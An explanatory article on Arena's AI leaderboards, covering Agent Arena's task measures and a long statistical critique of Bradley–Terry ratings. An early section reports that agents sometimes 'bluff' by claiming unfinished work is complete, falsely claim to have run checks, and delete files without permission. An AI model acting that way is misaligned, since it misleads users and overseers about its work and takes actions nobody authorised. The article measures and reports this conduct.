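In 2026 Arena began to rank models on more than votes between two answers. Agent Arena, which opened in June, covers agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as web search and a command line. Visitors bring their own work, and in one week they set 160,480 tasks. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%.

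Arena assigns a model to each session at random and compares the results with those of an average model. At launch it averaged five measures:

- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
- whether the agent carried out corrections to the user's satisfaction
- how quickly it recovered from a failed command
- whether it tried to use tools that don't exist

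Arena can record failed commands and invented tools without relying on anyone's taste. These measures also cover many steps of a task, which largely resolves the objection about single exchanges. Random assignment prevents models from benefiting by attracting easier tasks, but users still choose to come to the site, and Arena still has to decide how much each measure counts.

The other measures rely on users to notice what went wrong. Arena found that agents sometimes present unfinished work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who misses the gap may mark the task as a success. In October 2026 Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the index measures deceptive claims of completion, false attribution and actions the user never authorised. It covers 27 models and 90,000 sessions. Arena found that even leading models sometimes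 deleted files without permission or falsely claimed to have made checks.

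## Whether one rating per model fits the votes

Arena would have to reduce its votes to one rating per model even if its voters were perfectly representative and caught every error. Under the rating formula, the odds of model A beating model B and of B beating model C determine the odds of A beating C. Real votes can break this rule in two ways.

### Cycles and wrong odds

In a cycle, A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. This violates transitivity, the property that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Cycles can arise even if every voter has a consistent ranking. Imagine three equally large groups of voters:

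| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each model therefore beats one of the others by two to one and loses to the other by the same margin. Because each wins half of its battles overall, the Bradley–Terry model rates all three equal and predicts an even split for every pair. Ranking one of them first would be no better, because that model would still lose to one of the others by two to one.

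Ratings can also rank models correctly but get the odds between them wrong. Suppose A beats B by two to one and B beats C by two to one. The formula then requires A to beat C by four to one. If A wins by only three to two, the ranking A, B, C is still right, but no three ratings can reproduce all three results.

Multiplying the odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A detects both problems. If the votes follow the formula, the product is one. It is eight in the cycle and about 2.7 in the milder example. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that ratings can reproduce every win rate only if the product is one around every loop of models.

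Xing then tested 15,001 decisive votes between 32 models on Arena. Even the best-fitting ratings left 4.2% of the variation in the odds unexplained. Some mismatch is inevitable by chance, so Xing generated 2,000 sets of artificial votes that obeyed the formula exactly. On average, 2.5% of the variation in these sets was unexplained, and fewer than one in a hundred sets had as much unexplained variation as the real votes. Arena's votes therefore depart from the formula, but only slightly. After allowing for chance, Xing's estimate of the misfit is equivalent to roughly 15 rating points in the gap between a typical pair of models, or two percentage points in the win rate. The evidence for a misfit is weaker if ties count as half wins, as they do on Arena.

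Xing calls the unexplained part "cyclic", but the term covers wrong odds as well as true cycles, and no single loop of three models stood out. Bakshi and colleagues tested for cycles by fitting statistical models that describe each competitor with several numbers, which lets them represent cycles, and then predicting votes they had held back. The error fell by at most about 0.02%, and predictions for new pairs of competitors got worse. If strong cycles were common, these statistical models should have done much better, so the main problem seems to be wrong odds.

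### Versions of the same model

The formula's clearest errors involve models from the same family. Bakshi and colleagues used a log of 1.8 million votes to measure decisiveness, meaning how steeply the odds of winning rise with the score gap. They compared pairs of related models with pairs of unrelated ones, first using only votes that picked a winner and then counting ties as half wins, as Arena does.

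| Kind of pair | Decisiveness, decisive votes only | Decisiveness, ties as half wins |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models | 1 | 1 |
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.19 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 | 1.06 |

With a multiplier of 1.37, a 100-point lead over another version of the same model has the effect of a 137-point lead, which raises the expected win rate from 64% to 69%. For example, Meta's Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, but their results against shared opponents implied a win rate of only 60.3%. These win rates correspond to rating gaps of about 105 and 73 points.

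An old idea in the theory of choice explains this. Someone choosing between two recordings of the same piece of music can ignore the music and judge the performance, but if the pieces are different, taste may decide the choice and a slightly better performance matters less. Similarly, two versions of a chatbot tend to organise their answers in the same way, make the same jokes and struggle with the same questions. These shared features cancel out in a direct comparison, so a small improvement decides more of the votes than it would between unrelated chatbots.

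Some direct evidence for this comes from PRISM, a separate study in which people rated several answers to the same prompt. Ratings for two versions of a model were much more strongly correlated (0.50) than ratings for unrelated models (0.14), but this result comes from only two pairs of versions. In Arena's 2025 data, pairs with more similar wording were also more decisive, and this accounted for nearly all of the family effect, though it did not in the 2024 data.

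Xing instead attributes the failure of a single score to voters' limited attention, which may lead them to notice a large difference in one pair of answers and miss an equally large one in another. If this is right, votes between models that are hard to tell apart should look less decisive, but Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between near-copies were more decisive. Near-copies also produce more ties, at 44% of votes compared with 35% for unrelated models. Voters comparing near-copies seem either to see no difference or to agree on which answer is better.

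Launch timing is unlikely to explain the effect. The multiplier for versions was still 1.36 when Bakshi and colleagues gave every model a separate score each week, and unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other did not show the effect. The multipliers for the smaller 2025 release were also above one, though less certain.

Correcting for family ties makes little difference to the leaderboard as a whole, since about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. The correction moved the average model by 2.2 rating points and no model by more than 8, and no two models from the same family swapped places. It does matter to a company that wants to know how often users will prefer its new version to the old one. Bakshi and colleagues estimate by simulation that about 260 direct votes between the two versions would give that win rate to within three percentage points. With votes against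 other opponents, the estimate would stay about 2.5 percentage points off however many votes the company collected.

### How the prompt mix decides a ranking

Two models can rank in opposite orders on different tasks. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one task and 20% of the time on another. If x is the share of prompts from the first task, B's overall win rate is 0.9x + 0.2(1 − x). B leads D only when x is above 3/7, or about 43%.

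| Share of prompts from the first task | B's win rate against D | Rating gap this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | B ahead by about 380 |
| 70% | 69% | B ahead by about 140 |
| 43% | 50% | level |
| 30% | 41% | D ahead by about 65 |
| 0% | 20% | D ahead by about 240 |

Both models are the same in every row. D is the better choice for a reader who mostly needs a model for the second task, even when the leaderboard puts B far ahead. Arena's category rankings can help such a reader.

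### What happens when models leave

A changing prompt mix also causes a problem when Arena retires models, because a retired model's record covers only prompts from the time it was active. Singh and colleagues simulated 1,000 battles drawn mostly from one task, followed by 1,000 that shifted towards another. They ran the simulation once with four models (A, B, C and D) throughout and once with D retired halfway. When D was retired, A and D finished lower than in the first run, while B and C finished higher.

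B's results against D show why. If the first task supplies 90% of prompts in the first half and 10% in the second, B beats D 83% of the time in the first half and 27% in the second, for an average of 55%. If D leaves at the midpoint, only the 83% is recorded, because D is gone before most prompts come from the task where it is stronger. The software fits all the ratings together, so the distortion also affects models that had no part in those battles.

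Singh and colleagues chose the win rates in their simulation, and a swing from 90% to 20% is extreme. The simulation shows that retiring models can reorder a leaderboard, but not how often this has happened on Arena. They found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by early 2025, though Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. In its reply, Arena promised to explain its retirement rules more clearly and mark retired models. Marking them would warn readers that a rating is old but would not correct it. Arena disputed several other claims in the paper but did not address this simulation.

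Removing models can also break the chain of battles that makes ratings comparable. If two groups of models never meet, even indirectly, Arena could add 500 points to every rating in one group and the ratings would fit the votes equally well. If the groups do meet but one wins every time, no finite ratings fit the votes best. Singh and colleagues ran another simulation, with seven models. The ranking was correct when every pair could meet, but wrong for four models when only some pairs could.

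Arena's main ranking was far from this danger in 2024. The log that Bakshi and colleagues used contains 129 models and 2,650 pairs with at least 50 decisive votes each, or an average of about 41 well-tested opponents per model. Rankings for narrow categories are more at risk. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) found that among Italian creative-writing prompts, o3 had beaten one of Amazon's Nova models and Llama 4 Maverick had beaten GPT-4.1 mini. Neither model in the first pair had been compared with either model in the second, but the formula still ranked all four.

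### Voters who want different things

The same ranking can describe very different groups of voters. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with six models, A to F, and two imaginary populations. In the first, 60% of people rank the models from A to F and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. The second has ten equal groups whose rankings vary, but everyone's favourite is A, B or C, and everyone puts F fourth.

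In both populations, every model beats each model later in the alphabet by 60 to 40, so Bradley–Terry ranks them from A to F. If people try the top three, everybody in the second population finds their favourite, but 40% of people in the first find only the three models they like least. However many votes Arena collects on separate pairs, it cannot tell the two populations apart unless it also knows which votes come from the same person.

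These votes contain no cycle, but they break the odds rule. A beats B by three to two and B beats C by three to two, so the formula predicts that A will beat C by nine to four. A actually beats C by three to two. Disagreement between voters can therefore produce the small misfit that Xing measured, even if every voter is careful and consistent.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose that a list of the top k models is fair if no more than 1/k of users prefer some omitted model to everything on the list. The first population fails this standard for the top three, because 40% of users prefer F to A, B and C, and the limit is 33%. Haghtalab and colleagues also simulated users from Arena data, treating each of the 20 largest prompt categories as a group of people with similar tastes. When users within each group were very similar, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed the standard for the top four and top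 five. It failed only for the top five when they differed more, and passed for every list length when they differed greatly.

Real visitors ask about several subjects and don't belong to one category, so the simulation doesn't measure how many people Arena's top five leaves out. Haghtalab and colleagues' alternative ranking met their standard in every simulation. However, it requires the site to choose each visitor's pairs based on earlier votes, so Arena can't compute it from its existing records. HUMAINE's differences by age are better evidence that real groups disagree, although they come from a different set of people.

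Moondra and colleagues make the much stronger claim that the overall ranking is "largely misleading" because preferences vary by language. They analysed about 89,000 decisive votes from 2025 and found that 72% cancelled out, meaning that each vote for one model over another was matched by an opposite vote on the same pair. This need not mean that voters are deeply divided, because the rating formula would predict the same figure for models 100 points apart. The stronger model wins 64 of every 100 votes and the weaker wins 36, so 36 votes on each side cancel. People with identical tastes would also produce this figure if the better answer varied from prompt to prompt.

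Moondra and colleagues also report that a single ranking gave the winner a chance of roughly 65% or more in only about a fifth of votes, while a set of five rankings covered over 96%. A vote counted as covered if any of the five predicted it well, which is an easy standard to meet. Five rankings that confidently picked winners by coin toss would cover about 97% of votes, since all five would be wrong on only about one vote in 32.

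The paper's language groups could also have as few as 50 votes for up to 52 models, and it tested each ranking on the same votes used to compute it. With so little data, a ranking can show large gaps between models by chance. Random groups of votes did show smaller gaps, which supports a real language effect if those groups were equally small. Models plausibly differ in how well they write Arabic or Polish, but a convincing estimate would need votes that were not used to compute the rankings. The paper also understates differences between models by equating a 50-point gap with a 53% win rate, which should be 57% on Arena's scale.

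### Careless and missing votes

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), Zhao, Rush and Goyal found that making 10% of votes careless moved two of three models by five places in the ranking.

How serious this is depends on how close the models' ratings were. If visitors cast 10% of all votes at random, a 100-point lead shrinks only to about 90, so only models that were nearly level should change places. Models five places apart can be nearly level. Among the top ten on the Text leaderboard of 22 November 2026, they differed by about 14 points on average, which gives the higher-rated model a 52% win rate.

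*Dropping just a handful of preferences can change top large language model rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing a few votes can change which models rank highest. The researchers searched for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, so ordinary gaps in the data would change it less. If a model has won 1,000 of 2,000 battles against equal opponents, deleting ten of its wins lowers its rating by less than two points, while its confidence interval extends about 15 points in each direction. A handful of votes can therefore swap that model with a neighbour only if the two were already almost tied.

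Arena's published ranks allow for this, because models with overlapping intervals can share a rank. The result is therefore a good reason not to call a model "number one" because of a two-point lead, but it gives little reason to doubt a lead of 100 points.

### The founders' defence

In their 2024 paper, Arena's founders defended the rating as a best-fit summary of the votes that is still meaningful, and still has a valid confidence interval, even if the formula is wrong. Haghtalab and colleagues explain that the founders also weight the votes so that pairs of models the site shows more often don't dominate the result.

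This answers the objection that ratings are meaningless unless every pair obeys the formula. With a misfit as small as the one Xing found, the summary is usually a good one for models that are far apart. But knowing the best-fit score precisely doesn't tell a reader which of two close models people prefer. Xing constructs an example in which the two conflict. These figures are one version of it:

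| Battle | Wins per 100 battles |
|---|---|
| A against B | A 60, B 40 |
| A against C | A 60, C 40 |
| B against C | B 88, C 12 |

A beats both of its rivals, but Bradley–Terry ranks B first. When every pair meets equally often, the model with the most total wins ranks highest, and B has 128 to A's 120. B leads by about 20 points, so the formula predicts that it would beat A 53% of the time, but B wins only 40% of their battles. Collecting more votes would reduce the uncertainty in B's lead without bringing the prediction closer to 40%.

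The order A, B, C would be correct for someone who wants the model that most voters prefer to each alternative. B might suit someone who cares more about how convincingly a model beats weak ones. The founders don't choose between these aims in their defence.

A best-fit score also can't show why two models are close. Xing proves that votes alone cannot distinguish equally good answers from answers whose difference voters failed to notice. Recording how long people take to decide might help. In a visual experiment that Xing reanalysed, participants took 2.2 seconds on average when two options were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Timing would be harder to interpret on Arena, where reading longer answers also adds to the time before a vote.
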